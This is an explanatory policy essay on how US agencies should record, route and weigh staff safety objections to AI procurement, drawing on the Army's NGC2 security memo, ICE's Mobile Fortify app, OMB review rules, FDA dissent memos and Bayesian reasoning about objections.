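# How government agencies should weigh internal safety objections to buying and deploying AI

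## Who objects, who decides and what counts as a safety objection

Government agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) for work ranging from drafting letters to directing troops. Some agency staff examine each system before it goes into use, and sometimes one of them objects. An internal safety objection is a reasoned statement by agency staff that a system, or a planned use of it, carries a risk that should stop, delay or change its purchase or deployment. An official with more authority, who often knows less about the system, then has to decide how to respond.

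The US Army faced such an objection in 2025 over Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that combines data from many military systems into one picture of the battlefield. In July the Army awarded prototype work to a team led by the defence company Anduril. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, General James Rainey of Army Futures Command described the deal as a relationship "built on shared purpose, speed, and trust". On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's chief information office, signed a memo reporting "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" in an early version, according to Mark Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. According to the Reuters report in The Sunday Guardian, users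 could reach data regardless of their clearance, the platform did not log what they did, and it hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk".

Anduril answered that this was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns, as BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. The Army also said it had mitigated the risks.

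Chiulli was also the authorizing official on the prototype, the person whose formal approval it needed, and so could both warn about it and refuse it. Civilian agencies usually give these roles to different people. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies that the impact assessment for consequential uses of AI should be checked by an independent reviewer, someone inside the agency who did not work on the system. The reviewer's comments go to a named official, who signs to take responsibility for going ahead with a known risk. This signature is the risk acceptance. If the official signs while the objection is neither withdrawn nor fully met, the decision is an override.

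### The decisions at which staff can object

An agency takes several separate decisions between a product's first appearance in a catalogue and its everyday use.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listing a product for purchase | A central buying agency | Whether any agency should buy it, and for what |
| Awarding a contract | Contracting officer | Whether the product is safe on the agency's network |
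| Authorizing it on a network | Security authorizing official | Whether a given use is lawful and accurate enough |
| Approving a particular use | The official who accepts the risk | Other uses, and later versions |
| Widening that use | The same official, or the head of the unit that takes it up | Whether the earlier tests and legal analysis still hold |

Listing makes a product easy to buy. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, went a step further in August 2025 and launched USAi.gov, a platform where agencies can adopt general-purpose AI. Clara Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes the criticism that this could lead agencies to adopt AI hastily and without proper oversight. A reviewer at this stage can object only to the product itself, because nobody yet knows whether agencies will use a chatbot to summarise meeting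 notes or to help sort asylum claims.

An agency can most easily turn an objection into a binding term before it awards the contract, because afterwards it has to negotiate for anything it left out. *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) sets out the Interior Department's procedure. Programme staff evaluate foreseeable uses and document the risks, and evaluators test the product where they can. The contracting officer then writes the terms, which can require the vendor to roll back a new version that misses its performance standards or to supply patches for critical vulnerabilities within 30 days.

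Winning a contract does not give an information system its authorization to operate, the formal security approval it needs before an agency may run it. NGC2 had its prototype contract weeks before Chiulli's memo. One authorization also does not cover every network. Sean Courtney, a naval officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), his study of how the US services buy AI, that approval on the Army's enterprise network does not carry over to devices in the field, which need their own assessment.

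Vought also kept approval of a use separate from authorization of the system. How much testing a use requires depends on whether the agency classes it as high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. Staff can object to that classification. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category. But hiring and pre-employment screening are on Vought's list of purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact where the AI is a principal basis for the decision. A reviewer who believes that managers will simply interview whoever the software ranks highest should contest the classification first.

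Widening a system's use is the decision most likely to be made without anyone treating it as a decision. Customs and Border Protection used biometric identity checks mainly at ports of entry. By June 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given its officers Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people inside the country by face or fingerprint. Unlike a traveller at a border desk, a stranger on the street has not presented a document and does not expect a check, and the photograph is probably worse. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised the general problem that one part of a department will pick up a model that another part reviewed for a different mission, though the privacy analysis may be "entirely different".

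By July 2026 the Army had chosen Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, DefenseScoop (2026) reported, and was preparing to extend parts of the system to more units. Officials told reporters that every application now passes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). That partly answers Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications, but security scans do not address reliability. In the same trials, some soldiers lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned the tablets.

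### The people, what they know and what they gain

Programme managers know the need a system should meet and the schedule for meeting it, and their superiors judge them on delivery. Courtney quotes the January 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" and ordered the department to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. At Interior, McInerny and Brandon suggested recognition and bonuses for "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up the mission, but proposed no matching reward for a well-founded objection.

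There is a case for paying staff bonuses for accepting risk. Staff who expect blame for every failure and no credit for timely approval will refuse too often, and incident reports don't count the people who go without a useful service as a result. But a bonus corrects that bias only if someone later checks which approvals were responsible, because a bonus paid on signing rewards any approval.

The contracting officer knows procurement law and the terms of the deal, and is responsible for making an award that will survive a challenge. That role gives the officer real power over how the wording is interpreted. Under the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), for example, only contracting officers can say definitively how the department's AI buying rules affect its contracts. But few contracting officers will know how a model behaves on hard cases.

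Security authorizing officials know the network and its weaknesses. They would take the blame for a breach and get little thanks for speed, so they are likely to object and reformers are likely to target them. *Outpaced*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the authorization process as a major barrier to getting secure systems to soldiers quickly, and Courtney says the wait is usually three to six months or longer.

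Testers know better than anyone else in an agency how a system performed under trial conditions, and their professional standing depends on the quality of that evidence. But according to Courtney, each military service sets its own threshold for sufficient evidence, so the Navy's testers don't presume that a model is acceptable because Air Force testers have certified it. When testers call a system untested, they sometimes mean that their own service hasn't tested it.

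Privacy and civil-rights officers know the law and the people the system will affect, but it is less clear what they gain by objecting. Under the Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, the chief privacy officer no longer has to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, only that it "complies" with them, FedScoop found. The department has also reportedly removed several career privacy and records officials at Customs and Border Protection. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they had questioned the legality of orders to label privacy reviews as drafts and so keep them from public release. That dispute was about disclosure, not the safety of a particular AI system, but colleagues are likely to consider the removals when deciding whether to put a privacy objection in writing.

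Vought gave each agency's chief AI officer the job of both promoting AI and overseeing compliance with the safeguards. Some are career officials with technical staff, while others, Langevin found, are acting in the post or combine it with unrelated work. Rank also matters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, noted in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Defense Department's AI chief reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, then began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. A dispute must now go through one more official before it reaches the top of the department.

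The agency head usually knows better than anyone else in the agency what the president and Congress want, but knows the least about the system. Heads can delegate the decision to accept risk, and Vought encouraged them to give it to officials who answer for the mission outcome of the AI use. The official who signs will therefore often be the one with the most to gain from going ahead. Supporters of that arrangement can reply that this official, unlike a security reviewer, also suffers the consequences of delay, and so is the only person in a position to weigh them against the risk. Both points are true, so it is important that the objection reaches the signer in the objector's own words.

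### Four kinds of objection

The kind of answer an objection needs depends on what the objector alleges. An agency that gives the wrong kind has not addressed the objection, no matter how much work it did.

Some reviewers object that the system fails at its task, either by giving wrong outputs or by stopping when people need it. Test results from realistic conditions answer this objection if they show error rates that the agency can compare with those of its existing process. A repair also answers it if someone repeats the test afterwards. A demonstration staged by the vendor does not answer it.

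Others object that the system can be attacked or that it leaks information, as with NGC2. An agency answers this objection by fixing the vulnerability and having someone test it again, or by limiting what an intruder could reach. Axios reported that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one NGC2 application and automatically quarantined the application while investigators looked into it. This is evidence that a control works, and it is worth more than an assurance that the concern applies to an older version.

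Technical improvements may not resolve an objection that the use is unlawful or harms people's rights. If a privacy officer thinks that ICE lacks authority to scan faces in the street, a more accurate app would not resolve the objection, and an app that never erred would make the intrusion more complete. To address such objections, the agency needs a legal basis for its purpose, or a narrower purpose. If the harm comes from mistaken decisions, it may also need a working appeals process.

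Finally, a reviewer may object that nobody has tested the system enough. This objection is about the evidence, so it can be correct even if the system later turns out to be excellent. Only more evidence can answer it, either from further test and evaluation (organised trials of whether a system works and is safe in its intended use) or from a small trial that the agency can stop. Months without a reported incident are weak evidence if nobody was looking for incidents. The objection is also easy to raise and hard to settle, because more testing is always possible. The official can act on it if the reviewer names the test and the result that would be good enough.

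A single memo can include several kinds of objection. Chiulli's cited a vulnerability to attack, untested applications and, as quoted by ExecutiveGov, a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". A patch would resolve the first complaint but not the other two.

### Vendors' limits and outside critics

A company that sells AI may prohibit certain uses in its contract. Its reasons may match those of a worried employee, but its limits are contract terms, which the agency can accept, renegotiate or avoid by buying elsewhere. Current defence policy opposes such limits. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy.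 None of this concerns dissent by the government's own staff. An official who dismisses an employee's warning about reliability as a vendor's attempt at control is confusing two kinds of objection.

Outside critics lack an insider's access and have no place in the approval process. In November 2025 a coalition criticized ICE for using Mobile Fortify without a privacy impact assessment specific to the app, in a letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2025). The coalition relied on released documents and press reports of leaked emails, and ICE could deploy the app without replying. A privacy officer making the same point before approval would have had the technical file and been entitled to the approving official's attention. Outside criticism can still be right, and if staff adopt it, it becomes an internal objection that the agency should judge on its reasons.

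### Sensitive settings

The same fault matters more in some settings than others. A setting is sensitive when a wrong output can do serious harm and either the harm is hard to reverse or the affected person cannot effectively contest the result before it takes effect.

Two uses that Langevin discusses show how the parts of this definition work. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs REACH VET, which uses predictive models to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. A false alarm leads to an unneeded call, which is awkward but brief. A missed case may end in a death, and the veteran never learns that there was a result to contest. Medicare's planned WISeR trial would use AI to speed up decisions on advance approval for certain treatments. A patient can appeal a refusal, but winning the appeal after three months does not undo the delay, and Langevin expects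 older and medically complex patients to find automated decisions harder to challenge. By contrast, a tool that tidies internal meeting notes meets no part of the definition.

Sensitive settings overlap with high-impact AI, but the two are not the same. The legal category depends on how much the AI's output drives the decision, so an agency can take a system out of it by arguing that a human makes the decision. Officers can still detain the wrong person after a false face match, however the agency classifies the system. The memorandum that defines the category also does not cover AI in weapons or intelligence systems, where errors can be the hardest to reverse.

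### Civilian and national security systems

Vought's rules for US agencies exclude AI that forms part of a national security system, meaning a government information system used for military, intelligence or similar work. Civilian departments have copied the exclusion into their own policies, as the Department of Transportation (2026) did in July. The exclusion applies to particular systems rather than whole agencies, so the rules will normally cover a payroll tool in the Defense Department but not the same underlying model in a command system. Intelligence agencies are a further exception, because Vought encouraged them to follow the safeguards for high-impact AI but did not require it.

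The rules for national security systems are still changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, which replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and ordered a governance policy for AI in these systems within 90 days, by 3 September. The policy should be as consistent with the civilian rules as is "appropriate". *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Jane Edwards, 2026) reports that, a week after NSPM-11, the president re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the bodies responsible for writing the policy. No public text of the policy had come to light by early December. So while a reviewer in a civilian agency can point to a government-wide rule that puts the reviewer's comments in front of the person who signs, a reviewer working on a battlefield system has to find that right, if it exists, in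 the department's own directives.

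## Putting an objection on the record

An official who receives a vague warning can only trust its author or ignore it. A reviewer can avoid this by making the objection specific enough for a stranger to check, answer or act on.

### From a worry to a usable objection

In a hypothetical case, an immigration agency plans to use an AI translation tool in asylum interviews, and one of its language specialists emails the project manager: "This tool isn't reliable and we shouldn't use it with vulnerable people." The specialist may well be right, but the manager can't tell from this what went wrong, how often it happens or what to fix. Here is the same objection in a form the manager can use.

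| Part | What the specialist writes instead |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version 4.1, translating Dari into English in first asylum interviews with no interpreter present |
| Harm | The tool sometimes drops a "not", so an officer could reject a true claim as inconsistent |
| Evidence | The English reversed the meaning of 11 out of 200 recorded answers. The recordings, settings and marked transcripts are in the project folder, and another Dari speaker can repeat the check in a day |
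| Confidence | Almost certain that the fault is real, but unsure how common it is in live interviews, because all the recordings came from one office |
| What would remove the objection | An interpreter in every interview, or a new version that reverses none of 600 fresh answers |
| Answer needed by | 14 March, three days before the first office starts using the tool |

Recording the version number in an objection prevents a common stalemate over whether its findings are out of date. When Anduril dismissed the Army's NGC2 memo as an outdated snapshot, the useful question was which build the memo covered and whether the current one still had the same faults. The intended use matters too, because a translation tool that is too poor for asylum interviews may be good enough for office notices.

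The specialist gives a separate confidence level for each of the memo's two claims, that the fault exists and that it is common. A single "fairly sure" for both would have given the manager little idea of how confident the specialist was in each.

The test needs 600 answers because a short demonstration proves almost nothing. At the 5.5% error rate the specialist found, an unrepaired tool would still give 20 answers without a reversal about one time in three. If the true rate were one in 200, the chance of 600 clean answers in a row would be 0.995^600, or about 5%. A clean run of that length is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower than one in 200, provided the errors are independent. The answers have to be fresh because a vendor could tune the tool to the old ones. Vought encourages agencies to check for such tuning when they evaluate AI they have bought.

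Not every objector can fill in every row. A privacy officer who thinks a use is unlawful will cite a statute and describe where the data goes, but will have no experiment to repeat. Someone who objects that a system is untested can't be expected to supply test results. An employee who spots a danger the day before launch should send two lines immediately and the rest later. If managers accept only complete memos, they will mostly hear from people who have time to write them.

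### Where agencies keep objections

A civilian agency may keep records of objections to one AI system in four separate places, and people who check one often never check the others.

The AI impact assessment goes to the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact use, and the security assessment goes to the authorizing official. Because Vought kept these approvals separate, a security finding can stay in the security file while another official accepts the risk of the use.

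At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the paperwork for privacy staff begins with a privacy threshold analysis (PTA), a form describing what personal data a new system will collect and how the system will use it. The privacy office of the component, such as Customs and Border Protection (CBP), reviews the form and sends it to the department's Privacy Office, which decides whether the system needs a full privacy impact assessment or a public notice. In the template for its *I-901 Forms PTA* (2018), DHS called the form the Privacy Office's "official determination" of those requirements.

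The contract file holds the history of the purchase. An objection filed there can explain why the contracting officer insisted on a particular term, but managers who expand the system's use two years later have little reason to look there. An objector should therefore file the memo where the relevant official will read it and put a reference to it in the other files.

### The independent reviewer's comments

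Vought's memorandum guarantees that one objector's comments, those of the independent reviewer, reach the person accepting the risk. Before an agency deploys a high-impact use, its staff must complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the likely effects on people's rights, including the effects of not using AI. The reviewer must then identify "any potential concerns or gaps". The agency must include any comments from the reviewer in the assessment's documentation and share them with the person accepting the risk "when that determination is made".

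An official who has followed these steps can't credibly claim later that nobody raised the problem. But the official does not have to answer the comments, and the signature shows only that someone accepted the risk. An agency that wants reasons has to require them in its own policy. Vought also set no minimum time for reading the comments, so they could arrive on the morning of the signature. The agency picks the reviewer, who may report to the person who wants the system.

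The rule also covers only the reviewer. An engineer who built the system or a tester who worked on it during development may know its faults best, but their involvement disqualifies them from reviewing it. Agencies must, where appropriate, let end users submit feedback on a high-impact use, so an officer who uses the tool has some way to complain. However, the memorandum doesn't require agencies to pass that feedback to the official who signs. A dissenting employee's best route is probably to give the reviewer a written objection and ask the reviewer to attach it to the comments.

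Many uses never reach a reviewer. The review requirement does not apply to AI outside the high-impact category or to small, short pilots that the chief AI officer has certified. The officer can also waive it for a particular system.

### Records duties

A safety objection emailed to a project manager will usually be a federal record. The Federal Records Act applies to every agency employee, whatever the AI is for, and requires agency heads to make and preserve adequate records of their agency's decisions. Emails and chat messages can be records. Under the National Archives' regulations, a draft is also a record if staff circulated it for comment or approval and it contains unique information that helps explain what the agency did. Employees who conduct official business from a personal account must copy the message to an official account or forward it there within 20 days. Nobody may destroy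 a record without the National Archives' authorisation.

The Act requires an agency to keep the objection, but the agency could comply by leaving it in a mailbox that the signing official never sees. Agencies may also fail to comply. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Hassan (2026) published a letter about record retention at DHS that cited a 2022 complaint over deleted text messages and an October 2025 lawsuit by the watchdog group American Oversight. Staff who raise a concern by text message should also put it in a document.

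The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the files behind its significant decisions under the laws it administers, such as whether to approve a drug, to reveal "significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution". This is the rule's text as FindLaw lists it for January 2025. Any employee working on the matter may add a signed memorandum of individual views. So may an employee who used to work on it, as long as other assignments don't suffer. Once the author has signed and dated the memo, nobody may alter or remove it, and corrections go into a new document.

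The memo's author must also stick to the factual, scientific or legal issues, list everyone who received a copy, and leave out intemperate remarks and personnel complaints. If the memo reports a colleague's views, the colleague gets a copy. Memos that staff write but keep out of the file have "no status or effect", and an objection that an FDA scientist raises only in meetings is not official either.

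This is a better model for AI decisions than Vought's rule because it is open to everyone who worked on the matter and calls for a record of how the agency resolved the disagreement. It could encourage defensive memos, written so that the author can later say "I warned you", though the ban on undocumented charges should limit those. The FDA's drug centre also sensibly describes the outcome it aims for as "alignment", meaning that staff support a decision without necessarily agreeing with it. A reviewer can then help to carry out an approval while the dissent stays on file.

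The ban on alteration matters most where an agency edits its records over time. In 2026 DHS updated the public inventory entry for a tool that captures licence plates, a high-impact use. Tom Bowman, quoted by FedScoop, said the department "deleted every safeguard field". He conceded that the fields had only ever read "in-progress". Even so, a reader of the new entry could no longer tell that the safeguards had been unfinished.

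### Mobile Fortify

Privacy officers at CBP and ICE recorded a finding about the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify in a privacy threshold analysis from February 2025, before officers began using the app on the street. The news site 404 Media obtained the form under the Freedom of Information Act and described it that autumn in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*.

The form describes how the app works. An officer photographs someone, and the app checks the face against a CBP service built to verify travellers. If that finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a second database. The results can include a name, a date of birth, family relationships and possible citizenship status. People cannot decline the scan, and the government keeps the images for 15 years, even when they match nobody or the person is a US citizen.

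Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* quotes the officers' conclusion that the app "requires a Privacy Impact Assessment and a System of Records Notice". The second is a public notice that the Privacy Act requires for a new collection of personal records. ICE published no separate assessment and relied on one from May 2019 for its enforcement database. Biometric Update objects that the 2019 assessment dealt with the biometrics of people ICE already knew, not strangers on the street.

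An agency can reasonably reuse an old assessment when a new tool does the same job, and the officers' wording, as quoted, allowed ICE to argue that Mobile Fortify did. DHS's Privacy Office had been more exact in the department's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2022), a form on CBP's use of advertising identifiers, where it wrote that "a new PIA [privacy impact assessment] is required". If the officers reviewing Mobile Fortify had asked for a new assessment before launch, ICE would have found it harder to say that it had met the requirement, though it might have gone ahead anyway.

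DHS approved the app in May 2025. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn't Do What DHS Says* quotes WIRED's finding, from records it reviewed, that the department made this "hasty approval" possible by dismantling central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition. DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial site that reproduces the department's AI inventory, gives 20 May 2025 as the date the app became operational. The same entry lists testing, the AI impact assessment and independent review as in progress. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 the app was in active use but ICE had yet to identify its potential impacts. Agencies had until April to comply with Vought's memorandum or stop, so this was not yet a breach. But the signing official cannot read a reviewer's comments before launch if the review is still going on eight months later.

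By then, a reviewer could have cited evidence of errors. During one immigration raid, the app returned two different wrong names for the same woman, according to a CBP official's testimony obtained by 404 Media and reported in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE had described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of immigration status. One case can't establish the error rate, but it shows that a match can't be definitive. WIRED reported that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026.

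DHS moved to keep such forms from the public. In December 2025, about a month after 404 Media's report, its Privacy Office ordered staff to label all future privacy threshold analyses "draft", "pre-decisional" and "deliberative", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of WIRED's reporting. The department had previously published the forms or released them with redactions. The CBP officials had questioned this order before DHS reportedly removed them. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns against government secrecy, says the department fired the CBP official who had authorised the release to 404 Media and now treats even signed forms as drafts.

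The department has defended the data collection more readily than it has discussed the app. In October 2025 it told reporters that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". In an April 2026 letter that NPR obtained, acting ICE director Todd Lyons told members of Congress that ICE lawfully keeps information about people it encounters but does not arrest, and treats it as an official government record. That July, plaintiffs in a lawsuit alleged that DHS had used technology to identify people observing immigration agents and then retaliated against them, including by revoking their airport fast-track privileges (Fischler, 2026, *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents*). If the allegation is true, better accuracy would not have prevented the harm, because the technology worked.

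ICE also widened access. A later privacy threshold analysis, which reached the press in June 2026, describes a similar app for local police working with ICE. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Biometric Update thought the app was probably Mobile Fortify under another name and that more than 1,000 police agencies could receive it.

### Should objections be confidential?

The "deliberative" label invokes a protection in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold advice that staff gave before a decision. The theory is that people write more frankly when they don't expect their words to be published. In 2021 the Supreme Court read this protection broadly. It allowed two wildlife agencies to withhold draft opinions in which staff had concluded that a proposed rule would jeopardise protected species, because the drafts did not express the agencies' settled position.

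The theory is plausible for safety objections. A tester who is only 60% sure of a fault may decide not to write a memo that a competitor's lawyers or a hostile committee could one day quote. Recent dismissals give staff another reason for caution. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Gabbard fires FOIA officials after FPF request makes headlines*, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, reportedly fired an official who had helped to release an assessment in which most spy agencies disagreed with the administration's case for deporting Venezuelans. Nobody can count the objections that people decide not to write, so the size of this effect is hard to know.

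Mobile Fortify is a small piece of evidence against the claim that the prospect of publicity discourages frankness. The privacy officers recorded an inconvenient conclusion even though DHS still released these forms at the time. The order to label the forms as drafts came later, and the officials who objected to it lost their posts. If anything discourages frankness at CBP now, those removals are a more likely cause than the risk of a records request.

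Secret advice is also easy to ignore. While the form stayed inside DHS, outsiders could not know that the department's privacy officers had called for an impact assessment, and ICE faced no consequences for going without one. Once 404 Media had the form, the coalition that criticized ICE in November 2025 could cite it in its letter. That did not stop the app, so publicity does not guarantee that an objection will succeed, but it gave ICE's critics evidence.

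The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because frankness matters most before a decision and scrutiny afterward. US drug law already requires the FDA, when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, to publish a review that notes disagreements within its team and how the agency resolved them. An agency buying AI could likewise keep an objection confidential until the official signs, then publish it alongside the official's answer.

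Some details should stay private even then. Publishing the full NGC2 memo before the faults were fixed would have helped an attacker, and naming a junior analyst tells the public little. These are reasons to redact particular lines. Jeramie Scott, senior counsel at EPIC, argued similarly about the DHS forms that the law calls for narrow redactions, not wholesale secrecy. Where even a redacted objection would reveal too much, as with some weapons and intelligence systems, the agency can still give the full text to its inspector general or its congressional oversight committee.

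## Judging how much an objection should change the estimate of risk

Good reviewers sometimes object to sound systems and sometimes approve defective ones, so an official still has to decide how far to believe a well-written objection. The official should ask how often reviewers would raise a similar objection to a sound system, just as a doctor interpreting a positive test considers how often healthy patients test positive.

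### The updating rule

The standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, Bayes' theorem, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the system has a serious defect divided by the chance that it doesn't, before anyone has objected. The likelihood ratio is how often this reviewer objects to defective systems divided by how often they object to sound ones.

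Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of systems like this one have a serious defect, and that the reviewer objects to 60% of defective systems and 15% of sound ones. The prior odds of a defect are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, so an objection raises the odds to 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are defective, and the reviewer objects to 60 of those and to 135 of the 900 sound ones. That makes 195 objections, of which 60, or about 31%, are right.

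The objection has tripled the chance of a serious defect, to 31%. A manager could still correctly reply that the reviewer is probably wrong, since the odds against a serious defect are more than two to one. Whether 31% is too high depends on how serious the harm and the delay would be.

If a second reviewer with the same habits objects independently, the odds that the system is defective rise to 16 to 9, a probability of about 64%. A second reviewer who signs the first one's memo without checking anything would have signed it whether or not the system was defective, so that signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 31%. Most real cases fall in between. If the second reviewer half the time copies the first reviewer and half the time checks separately, the second objection raises the probability only to about 38%.

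Few agencies could supply real figures for any of this, and the result depends heavily on the prior. One objection from the same reviewer raises the chance from 2% to 7.5%, or from 30% to 63%. The official should take the prior from the record of similar systems, if there is one, and avoid counting a fact twice. If the prior is already high because of a known fault, a memo that describes the fault again is no reason to raise the estimate further.

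### What silence is worth

When the reviewer in the example raises no objection, officials can be somewhat more confident that the system is sound. That reviewer does not object to 40% of defective systems and 85% of sound ones, so silence lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to about 5%.

Suppose staff are afraid to speak, and fear cuts all objections to a third. The reviewer now objects to 20% of defective systems and 5% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is still 4, so an objection should raise the estimate of risk as much as before. But silence lowers the chance of a defect only to about 8.6%, because a frightened reviewer is silent about most systems, whether defective or sound.

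Fear may not suppress all objections equally. It might mainly deter reviewers who are unsure, in which case the few remaining objections deserve more weight. Fear might also be greatest around the worst systems, for example because a powerful manager is protecting a failing project. The figures for these cases are also illustrative, and all start from a 10% prior.

| Effect of fear | Objects to defective systems | Objects to sound systems | Chance of defect after an objection | Chance of defect after silence |
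|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| Cuts all objections to a third | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| Mainly deters the unsure | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7.4% |
| Worst where systems are defective | 12% | 10% | 12% | 9.8% |

Discouragement from a superior could plausibly cut objections to about a third. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), a randomised trial, 55 medical students assisted at a simulated operation after learning always to burn tissue before cutting it. The senior surgeon told some of them that their opinion was important and told others to do as he said and save their questions. He then instructed them all to cut without burning. Of the encouraged students, 23 out of 28 questioned the order and did not cut, compared with 8 out of 27 of the discouraged students, a little over a third of the encouraged group's rate. Every student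 faced a real error, so the trial can't show whether encouragement would also have produced more false alarms.

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly have to ask people about their own silence. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Their most common reason was fear of being labelled negatively and damaging their relationships at work. One man at a non-profit organisation said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything." The sample is small, and one such occasion is not much for people who had been in their current jobs for an average of four years. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*,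 a survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, asked about more specific behaviour. Among the 771 with clinical experience, 88% had had a safety concern in the previous month, and more than a third had kept quiet in a risky situation.

Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, including a laboratory experiment, in which Elizabeth Morrison and two co-authors linked silence to feeling powerless. A privacy officer who has watched managers ignore four memos may not write a fifth, even if nobody has threatened anyone.

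The best measurement of hidden complaints comes from a very different setting, a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer where Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. A supervisor who saw a leaked "yes" could not know whether the worker had really complained, but the researchers knew the share and could correct the total for it. Under ordinary questioning, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment by their supervisor. The protected method raised that figure by 290%. Neither chatting with workers to build trust nor leaving out the name of their team made a significant difference.

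Reporting harassment differs from reporting a software fault, and a victim has more to fear than a tester does. But Boudreau and colleagues suggest that reporting may be most suppressed in the workplaces with the worst problems. That situation is the bottom row of the table, where neither an objection nor silence is informative. An agency could use their method to estimate how many of its staff are holding back concerns about a system, although a garbled "yes" wouldn't identify the fault.

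The official can also learn more from a lack of objections by asking what each reviewer did. "No objection" should lower the estimate of risk if the reviewer spent two weeks with the system and had its error logs, but it should barely change the estimate if the reviewer received the file that morning.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle is a well-known case of staff and managers estimating the same risk very differently. Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300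 years and expected to lose one.

By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of exactly two losses was about 24% if the true risk per flight was 1 in 100, the engineers' figure, and less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure. Leaving out Challenger and the flights before it makes the comparison fairer, because the accident is the reason anyone collected the estimates. The remaining record, one loss (Columbia in 2003) in 110 flights, is still more than 300 times as likely on the engineers' figure as on the managers'.

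The 24 flights without a loss before the accident were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. If the risk of a loss were 1 in 100 per flight, NASA would still get through 24 flights safely 79% of the time, so the record favoured the managers' estimate over that one by only about 1.3 to 1. The flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. Officials reasoned that they had a safety factor of three because a seal failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was happening that nobody understood.

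Challenger alone can't establish that officials should believe the engineers. People remember the case because it ended in disaster, and there is no matching list of the warnings that engineers gave before flights that went well. Without such a list, nobody can work out the false-alarm rate, which is one of the two rates in the likelihood ratio. Feynman also interviewed engineers after the explosion, which may have made some of them more pessimistic.

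The engineers also disagreed with one another. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the risk for the shuttle's main engines alone at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000. An official who wanted to defer to the engineers would still have had to choose between estimates that differed by a factor of more than thirty.

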